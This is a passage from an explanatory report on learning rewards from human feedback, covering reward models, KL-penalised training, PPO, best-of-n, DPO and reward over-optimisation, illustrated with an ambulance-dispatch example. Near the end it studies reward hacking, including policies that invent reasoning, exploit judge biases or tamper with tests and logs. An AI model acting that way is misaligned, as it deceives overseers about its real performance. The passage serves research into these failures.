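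*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works out how much ambiguity remains under favourable assumptions. The expert takes better actions more often but not always, and the researcher knows both the discount factor and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. Even then, behaviour cannot distinguish a reward $r$ from

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s)$$

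Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\Phi$, the potential, can be any bounded function of the situation. Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 when an ambulance is standing in the town centre and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The altered reward then falls by five points whenever the last ambulance leaves the centre and rises by five points when one returns. Over a night that starts and ends with the centre covered, these changes cancel out. A dispatcher who cares only about waiting times would act the same way under either reward.

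This ambiguity is harmless as long as the county stays the same. If a new road changes how quickly ambulances return, the expected values built into $r'$ are out of date, the points may no longer cancel, and the two rewards can lead to different policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that observing an expert in sufficiently different environments can solve the problem without identifying the reward completely. The county could look for evidence in records from before and after a hospital moved, provided the dispatchers' aims stayed the same.

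Comparisons have the same problem. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons. But comparisons have practical advantages. Kaufmann and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning needs good demonstrations and struggles to produce a policy better than the demonstrator's, while a person can recognise good dispatching without being able to do it. They also suggest combining the two by starting from demonstrations and refining the result with human feedback.

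### Forms of reward model

A weighted sum is the simplest reward model and is still in use in 2026, for instance in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. It is especially useful for a public service because anyone can read the weights and object to them. But it can represent only what its features measure. If a resident thinks the sixteenth minute of a wait does more harm than the seventh, a weight on minutes cannot represent her view, though adding a feature for the square of the wait could.

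A neural network that takes in a clip or a text and outputs a single number can learn such patterns without anyone listing them. Rafailov and colleagues explain that, for language models, developers often start with a model that already writes answers and add a final layer that produces the score. The network can use anything in its input, including details that happened to go with the preferred answers in the training data. It also has no short list of weights for the county to inspect.

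Developers now also use some language models as generative reward models, which read two options and write which is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, study one kind that writes only the letter of the better option and another that writes out some reasoning first. Such models can draw on knowledge from their earlier training. A county could give one a written standard for good dispatching and the records of two nights to compare. Because the output is a comparison rather than a number, it also suits training methods that take comparisons directly.

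Machines now supply some of the original judgements too. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a model that handles images and text to label scenes from a simulated robot arm, in pairs or longer rankings, and then trains a separate reward model on those labels. This reduces the need for human labelling, but the resulting reward reflects human judgements only as far as the model's labels do.

### Keeping close to an existing policy

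A policy that simply maximises the learned reward would always follow plan B, however small its lead. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy. For a language model, this is the model as it was before RLHF, and for the county it could be current dispatch practice. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

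Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy produces option $y$, which may be a dispatch plan or a whole written answer. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away is penalised. (This is not the earlier $\beta$, which described how reliably people choose.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of behaviour on which the reward model is accurate, since true quality can fall when training goes too far beyond it, and it preserves variety in the answers.

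The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Multiply each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective leaves

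$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term with $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy chooses between plans A and B with equal probability each night, and the learned reward scores B 0.5 higher than A. After training, the odds in favour of B become $e^{0.5/\beta}$. The trained policy chooses B on 62% of nights at $\beta = 1$ and on 88% at $\beta = 0.25$. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.03 nats at $\beta = 1$ and 0.33 nats at $\beta = 0.25$.

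With $\beta = 1$, the policy chooses B on 62% of nights, which matches the share of residents whom the Bradley-Terry model expects to choose B. At $\beta = 0.25$, it chooses B on 88% of nights, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the extreme case preference collapse, because the resulting policy ignores minority preferences. The choice of $\beta$ therefore affects how much the minority's answers count.

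The reference policy matters just as much. If current practice follows plan B on only 5% of nights, the same reward with $\beta = 0.25$ raises this to 28% rather than 88%. If current practice never follows plan B, its probability remains zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies by the reference probability. The penalty protects the county from an untested policy, but it also favours current practice, which residents of the far district may want to change.

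### PPO, best-of-n and DPO

With only two plans, the policy can be calculated directly from the formula. A language model can write so many answers that calculating $Z$ would take far too much computation, so developers use other methods to approach the same optimum.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does this through trial and error. The policy produces a batch of answers, and the reward for each is the reward model's score minus $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which builds the KL penalty into the reward. Another network estimates what score to expect in each situation, and PPO raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. PPO also restricts how far each update can move the policy, whereas the KL penalty restricts the policy's total distance from the reference. Under a common setting of 20%, an action that starts with a probability of 50% gets no further credit in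 that round once it reaches 60%. Raheja and Pochhi describe PPO as flexible but unstable, since it requires careful tuning and several copies of the model.

In best-of-$n$ selection, the reference policy produces $n$ candidates and the computer uses the one with the highest reward, so the policy needs no further training. If the candidates come from the coin toss, plan B is chosen unless every candidate is A, so its probability is 75% with two candidates and 94% with four. Unlike in the formula, these probabilities don't depend on how much higher B's reward is. The method worked well in the dialogue experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, where gains levelled off at about 128 candidates, but producing 128 answers to every question is rarely practical. Scoring every candidate would be much easier for a dispatch program that chooses among a handful of ambulances.

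Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes the separate reward model. The formula for the best policy can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of probabilities, as in the proof above. In a comparison, $\beta \log Z$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\right)$$

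DPO uses this probability in the cross-entropy loss and adjusts the policy itself to fit people's choices. If 62% of residents choose B and the reference is the coin toss, the loss is lowest when the policy follows B on 62% of nights at $\beta = 1$ or 88% at $\beta = 0.25$, the same results as before. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty remains only implicitly, through the reference policy in the formula.

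That can be too weak. If every resident in a small sample chooses B, the DPO loss keeps falling until the policy always follows B, whatever the value of $\beta$. A separate reward model has a similar fault, because unanimous answers keep widening the gap between the rewards, but the developer can limit that gap before training the policy. Raheja and Pochhi describe identity preference optimisation, a variant with a fixed target for the gap. With the coin toss as reference and $\beta = 1$, the policy would follow B only 73% of the time, even after unanimous answers.

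In the original experiments, DPO did well with much less effort than PPO. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Raheja and Pochhi report later findings that PPO does better when the preference data lack variety.

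A county has another reason to keep a separate reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers can evaluate it in isolation and use it to train a policy on situations that nobody has labelled. Officials could also show residents how it scores new plans before using it to train a policy. DPO also implies a reward, but only through changes to the policy's probabilities.

### Collecting answers during training

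Christiano and colleagues, who trained the policy and the reward model at the same time, collected human comparisons for several kinds of task:

| Task | Human comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, with large differences between games |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
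| Running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Staying level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Succeeded for much of the time, with lapses when the background changed |

Contractors usually needed three to five seconds per comparison, and the longest experiments took about five hours of their time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

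In the Atari racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training the same algorithm on the true reward. The game gives points for overtaking, which an untrained policy rarely manages by chance, but people also rewarded progress towards it. In Q\*bert, another Atari game, training on human answers did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the robotics tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to exact scores, because the scores varied so widely in size.

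Christiano and colleagues kept asking questions throughout training because a policy encounters new situations as it improves. Early clips show a beginner's mistakes, and a reward model trained only on these clips must extrapolate to predict how people would judge skilled play, which is how the endless rallies in Pong arose. The researchers asked less often as training went on, at about half the rate after twice as many steps. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* still alternates between updating the reward model and the policy.

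Raheja and Pochhi present a related theorem about DPO and PPO. To guarantee the best policy, a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons needs data covering everything that any policy might do, while a method that generates new behaviour during training needs data covering only what the best policy does. But generating new behaviour without asking people about it adds no evidence about what they want, because the reward model's score for it is still a guess. If the county's program began to park ambulances at motorway junctions for the first time, comparisons of past nights would provide little evidence of whether residents approved. The county could simulate such nights and ask residents about them.

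### Accurate judges can train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues tested whether the reward model that best predicts preferences also trains the best policy. They used short stories, for which no formula measures quality. They first trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. In each pair, the story with more votes counted as better. This model was the gold evaluator, so the experiment treated its choices as correct. It picked the story with more votes in 79% of pairs held back from training.

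The gold evaluator then labelled almost 22,000 more pairs for training smaller models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, as judges. "Answer-Only" judges learned from examples of the correct verdict, while "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct verdicts. At every size, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the Answer-Only judges on a fixed set of story pairs.

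The researchers next trained policies to write stories, using an online form of DPO in which the judge compares new stories from the current policy. The judges' ranking mostly reversed, with Answer-Only judges producing the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. The uncertainty ranges excluded zero in only five of the eight settings, and they don't include variation between training runs.

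The same reversal appeared within the training of a single judge. A 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge reached 79.2% accuracy partway through training and 82.3% at the end, but the earlier version trained a better policy. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that because the judge was rewarded only for its verdicts, it could learn reasoning that worked on the original stories but failed on the policy's new ones. They didn't test this.

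Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the peak rating rose from 1,488 with an Answer-Only judge of the same size to 1,719 with one of 14 billion. Of the five penalty strengths tested, with $\beta$ from 0.1 down to 0.002, the weakest gave the highest gold rating. That result comes from these judges and a fairly short period of training, so it doesn't show that a weak penalty is safe in general.

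The study's largest weakness is its definition of a good story. The gold evaluator was an Answer-Only model from the same family as the judges, so it may have favoured policies whose judges had similar biases. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the Answer-Only side 42 times, close to an even split. No person rated the trained policies' stories. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories from the policy with an Answer-Only judge began with the same line, which human readers would probably have noticed.

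The evidence that judges should skip the reasoning is therefore weak, especially since the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned. There is better support for the finding that a more accurate reward model isn't always more useful, because the paper cites earlier studies that found the same with other reward models. A reward model that predicts 82% of residents' held-back answers is therefore not necessarily a better choice than one that predicts 79%. To compare them, the county would have to train a policy on each and ask residents to compare the resulting nights.

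## Over-optimisation of the learned reward

An accurate reward model can still train a bad policy. Training searches for the options with the highest scores, and an option can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. Past some point, the learned score may keep rising while the true reward falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

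### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Suppose the county has 100 candidate dispatch plans. Their true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent random error with the same standard deviation to each. On average, the highest score will be about 3.5, but the plan with that score will have a true value of only about 1.8, and the rest will be error. The best plan would have a true value of about 2.5.

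Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If the true value $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, a plan with score $s$ has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the errors are as large as the real differences between plans, on average half of a plan's score reflects its real value. If the errors double, only a fifth does. The winning plan then scores about 5.6 but is worth about 1.1, so the county would get a worse plan with a higher score than it would with the smaller errors.

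Even so, a higher score means a higher expected value under this rule. This kind of noise makes the reward model overestimate the true reward, but it cannot make the true reward fall as the score rises, so the fall must have another cause.

### Features that stop helping

Suppose residents compared nights on which the county kept zero, one or two spare ambulances in the far district, and that the true value of a night with $k$ of them is $4k - k^2$, which gives 0, 3 and 4. A reward model that adds two points per ambulance ranks all these nights correctly, but a policy trained on it will keep adding ambulances. With four, the learned reward is 8 but the true value is back to 0. With five, the learned reward rises to 10 while the true value falls to −5, because the rest of the county has lost its cover.

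The same can happen with answer length in language models. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy trained on it then produces answers far longer than any that people judged. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. They call this extremal Goodhart, a term from Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification, and call the effect of noise regressional Goodhart.

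A feature can also correlate with good results without causing them. On quiet nights callers wait less and crews finish early, so a reward model may learn to reward early finishes. But sending crews home early doesn't shorten anyone's wait. Answer length may be another such feature, if informative answers merely tend to be long. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this problem as causal Goodhart. Their remaining type, adversarial Goodhart, requires a policy that actively manipulates the score.

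### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring over-optimisation takes a very large number of judgements, because someone has to rate the policy's output repeatedly during training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ selection or by PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

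The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell.

One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 candidate answers, the one with the highest score from a small proxy was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado and its swirling air, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. Gold scores on single questions vary erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

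### Two formulas for the rise and fall

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

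Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. Both parameters depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise in the proxy mainly reduces $\alpha$, while $\beta$ mostly reflects features that stop helping outside the training data.

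For best-of-$n$ selection, the number of candidates $n$ determines the divergence: $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. The table shows an invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | Candidates needed | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | About 150 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | About 24 million | 0 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. In this case, choosing from 22,000 candidates gives no better result than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million gives no gain.

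The best-of-$n$ formula always reaches zero at four times the KL of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula falls more gradually, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The researchers acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small $d$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats, and then gave it an unusually strict test by running the experiment with 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new gold scores well. The proxy scores were harder to predict, and no simple formula fitted them.

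### What moves the peak

As the proxies grew larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies were hardly better than guessing, whatever their size. Four times as many new comparisons made a substantial difference, but going over the same ones four times didn't help at all. A neural network would therefore be a risky choice for a county with a few hundred answers, although the threshold applies to general questions put to a language model and is weak evidence of how many answers are needed to fit two or three weights.

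The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment covered only these two sizes.

The KL penalty protected less than its usual justification suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a strong penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any distance, penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a county could get the same protection by checking the policy often and stopping training in time, but it would need a measure other than the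 reward model to know when to stop.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, because each step starts from the previous policy and some of the change is unrelated to the reward. When the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

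The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If the county divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and fits a new reward model before each, the predicted gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$ compared with a single stage. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 4$, the predicted gain is about 1.2 with one stage and 4.0 with four. These figures are calculations rather than experimental results, and they assume that both coefficients stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The calculation must fail if the stages become too short.

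The gold model is the experiment's main limitation. Because the experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, it leaves out every case in which people's own judgements are mistaken. The proxies and the gold model also came from the same family of language models and may have shared errors that people would notice. The study therefore measures how a proxy departs from its labels, and a county would also have to account for errors in the labels themselves.

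### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a law that combines the number of comparisons $M$ with the KL budget $K$, which is the furthest the policy may move from the reference.

Their mathematical model is deliberately simple. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A request makes each response suitable with probability $p$, again independently. The reference policy picks a suitable response without knowing anything about rewards. The trained policy also sees the results of $M$ comparisons, between pairs that somebody chose before knowing the rewards or the request. The gain $\Delta$, its expected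 improvement over the reference policy, then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two limits separately, and the lower one applies. For the KL limit, a standard inequality gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Roughly, a budget of $K$ nats lets the policy pick the best of about $e^K$ responses, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$.

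The limit on data follows from counting the responses compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit any given request. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one gives an average result. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$, however the county fits its reward model.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. If the county takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, it learns their full ranking. A policy that then chooses the highest-ranked suitable response within its budget achieves a gain of the same order as the limit. For large $K$ and $M$, this gain is below the limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. With noisy answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the same limit holds and a similar policy approaches it, but needs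 more comparisons.

In practice, $K$ should be near $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one lets the policy move further than the comparisons can guide it. If $p = 0.01$, 10,000 comparisons give a budget of 4.6 nats, or about 270 candidates in best-of-$n$ selection. A million comparisons give 9.2 nats, or about 27,000 candidates. The attainable gain grows with the square root of the budget, so a hundred times as much data improves it only about 1.4 times.

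The test of the law used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Each proxy had ten versions, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each version then selected among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new requests, and its peak was the highest gold reward it reached at any number of candidates. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Curves based on $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted much worse.

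The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted about as well as the square-root curve ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better once the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of $M$. With noisy labels, which are closer to human judgements, the square-root curve had an $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963. The results clearly support the general point that returns to extra comparisons diminish very quickly.

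The advice about $K$ has less support than the law for $M$. The fits cover the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurs. In the theorem's mathematical model, a well-fitted proxy stops improving the policy once $K$ exceeds what the data support, but doesn't make it worse. The evidence that a larger budget can do harm comes from experiments such as Gao's. Nobody can measure $p$ directly, because it is a simplified way of expressing how far comparisons made for one request help with another. Overestimating $p$ tenfold raises the recommended budget by 2.3 nats.

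The assumption that matters most for a county is that rewards are independent, so learning that one response is good reveals nothing about responses outside the comparisons. Rewards for dispatch plans aren't independent in this way. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few waiting times, each judgement between two plans also helps to rank plans that no one has seen, and the limit on data doesn't apply. The limit is more relevant to a neural network that scores whole nights in detail. Real rewards also departed from the normal distribution in the four requests that Aouad and colleagues examined. The researchers used no human participants and trained no policy by reinforcement learning, since they only selected or reweighted existing answers.

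### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. In place of the gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

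As the policies moved further from the reference, their summaries improved and then got worse. With a weak penalty, the best results often came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the training data. The smallest models got worse almost immediately. The largest declined less, and the largest IPO models showed little or no decline. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is still uncertain.

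Length explained only part of the decline. A correction that discouraged long summaries did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models under a strong penalty, relied more heavily on length. Among models of the same size, how accurately a policy's implied reward predicted people's preferences had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries.

This happens because comparisons leave too much undetermined. Suppose one resident prefers plan A to plan B, another prefers B to A, and the reference policy uses both equally often. The DPO loss depends only on the odds between A and B, so it is lowest whenever the policy keeps those odds even. A policy that follows each plan on half the nights does this, but so does one that follows plan C on 998 nights in 1,000 and A and B on one night each, although nobody has expressed any view about C. An explicit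 KL penalty would penalise the second policy for departing from the reference. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces its implicit constraint only at the final optimum, not during optimisation.

For language models, the possible answers vastly outnumber those in any set of comparisons, so there are always answers that, like plan C, the comparisons don't cover. In a small artificial task with one comparison, all three methods shifted probability onto sequences that were not in the data. The study covers only training on fixed comparisons and models that are small by current standards, and it uses GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for people's. Its practical lesson still holds despite these limits. DPO has no separate reward model, so a county using it would have no rising proxy score to compare with a falling gold score and would have to test intermediate versions of its policy by other means.

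### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty does not limit the damage from faults in the reward model if the model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. With such errors, for any target for the learned reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

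A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the reference in KL divergence if it copies the reference almost all the time and very occasionally does something with an enormous score. Suppose the reference is current practice, and a night under it scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, perhaps because a fault in the dispatch log sometimes produces absurd figures. A new policy could raise that probability to $1/t$, and those nights would add at least 1 to the average score. The KL divergence would be about 0.08 nats at $t = 100$ and about 0.013 at $t = 1{,}000$. As $t$ grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the policy keeps its gain, but callers still wait as long as before.

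If the chance of a score above $t$ falls as $e^{-t}$, the same trick gives a KL divergence of about 0.94 nats at $t = 100$ and 0.99 at $t = 1{,}000$. The penalty then works as intended, because extreme scores are so rare under the reference policy that making them even slightly likely requires a large divergence from it.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL would both grow large. They argue that the danger is greater when developers hold KL at a fixed target, because a policy that already has a very high average score can then make the worst episodes more extreme and lose little by neglecting everything else.

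They also give a reassuring result, under stronger assumptions. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough can raise the true reward to any level. Independence is essential, and errors that merely average zero at every level of quality don't guarantee the result. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad nights exactly and makes random errors only on ordinary ones. The highest scores will then all belong to ordinary nights that the model overrated, and selecting harder will make the chosen nights more ordinary.

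To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random text were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for text with extreme scores. If a policy had produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, it would have moved more than 13 nats from its starting point and raised its average score by only a few hundredths.

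Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and both models are old. Kwa and colleagues attribute the over-optimisation to errors that depend on quality, for example when the features that earn a high score also make the answer worse. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would rule out heavy tails, but it can introduce a new fault. If a dispatch reward ignored waiting time beyond twenty minutes, it would penalise a ninety-minute wait no more than a twenty-minute one.

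### Whether a proxy can be safe to optimise

These results each concern a particular kind of error, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) covers imperfect proxies in general. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return, and proves that this is almost impossible when a policy may choose at random among actions. Unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, the condition holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, which means that it ranks all policies equally.

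Three dispatch plans are enough to show why:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Both rewards rank the plans in the same order. But suppose the county currently chooses between plans A and C by tossing a coin each night, which gives an average of 1.5 on either scale. Switching to plan B every night would raise the proxy reward to 2 but lower the true reward to 1. Because expected rewards are averages, a proxy must correctly represent the sizes of the differences between plans as well as their order.

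This proxy would be safe if the county could only follow one of the three plans. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, and for policies that never choose at random. Choosing from a short list of published plans is therefore much safer than training a program to decide every call. The theorem also shows only that some harmful switch exists, not how much harm it would do or whether training would lead to it.

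*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that takes more account of how people use proxies. Its definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under an existing base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions.

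In the invented best-of-$n$ case, the two definitions differ between 4 and 16 nats. The gold reward falls in that range while the proxy rises, so the proxy is hackable in Skalse's sense, but every policy there still does better than the starting one. Under the newer definition, the outcome counts as hacking only beyond 16 nats. The county would care about both points, because past 4 nats it has trained for too long, and past 16 nats residents would have been better off had it changed nothing.

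### More capable policies

Gao and colleagues cautioned that their formulas may break down for policies that can manipulate the score, which the policies they studied could not do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats such manipulation as part of the same problem as over-optimisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues observe that a score compresses many considerations into one number, so very different behaviour can earn the same reward. They hypothesise that stronger optimisation finds whichever behaviour earns the reward most easily, and that training a policy and its evaluator together may entrench the faults they share.

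The paper groups the results by what the policy exploits. The policy may exaggerate surface features such as length or politeness, or skip work that the score doesn't measure, for example by inventing the reasoning behind a correct answer. It may also exploit known biases of the model that judges it, or tamper with the tests and logs that produce the score. A dispatch program that marks calls as closed before an ambulance arrives would belong to the last group, and better answers from residents would not prevent it. The hypothesis organises earlier findings well, but it gives no estimate of how far a policy can be optimised against a particular score before the results get worse.

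It is unclear whether larger models make over-optimisation worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, collects mixed findings. More capable policies often exploit a badly specified reward more, larger reward models are harder to exploit, and larger models trained by DPO and similar methods deteriorate less. Most of the comparisons involve only two to five model sizes. The findings are compatible, since a stronger policy is better at finding errors in the reward, while a stronger reward model makes fewer of them. A county that switched to a more capable policy but kept its old reward model would have a policy better at finding errors, with no reduction in the reward model's errors.

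## Limiting and repairing a flawed reward

A county that suspects a fault in its reward can stop training sooner, make the learned score harder to exploit, keep the policy in familiar situations, or correct the reward. Each remedy addresses only some errors. A simulated COVID-19 epidemic is a useful test case because researchers deliberately left one term out of its reward and could measure the damage.

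### A lockdown reward with a missing term

Kompella and colleagues developed the simulator in 2020 to study how reinforcement learning could set pandemic restrictions. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe it in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Each simulated person is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered, and features such as the number of hospitals and the infection rate are based on data from Austin, Texas. Restrictions have five stages. Every day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and then raises, lowers or keeps the stage.

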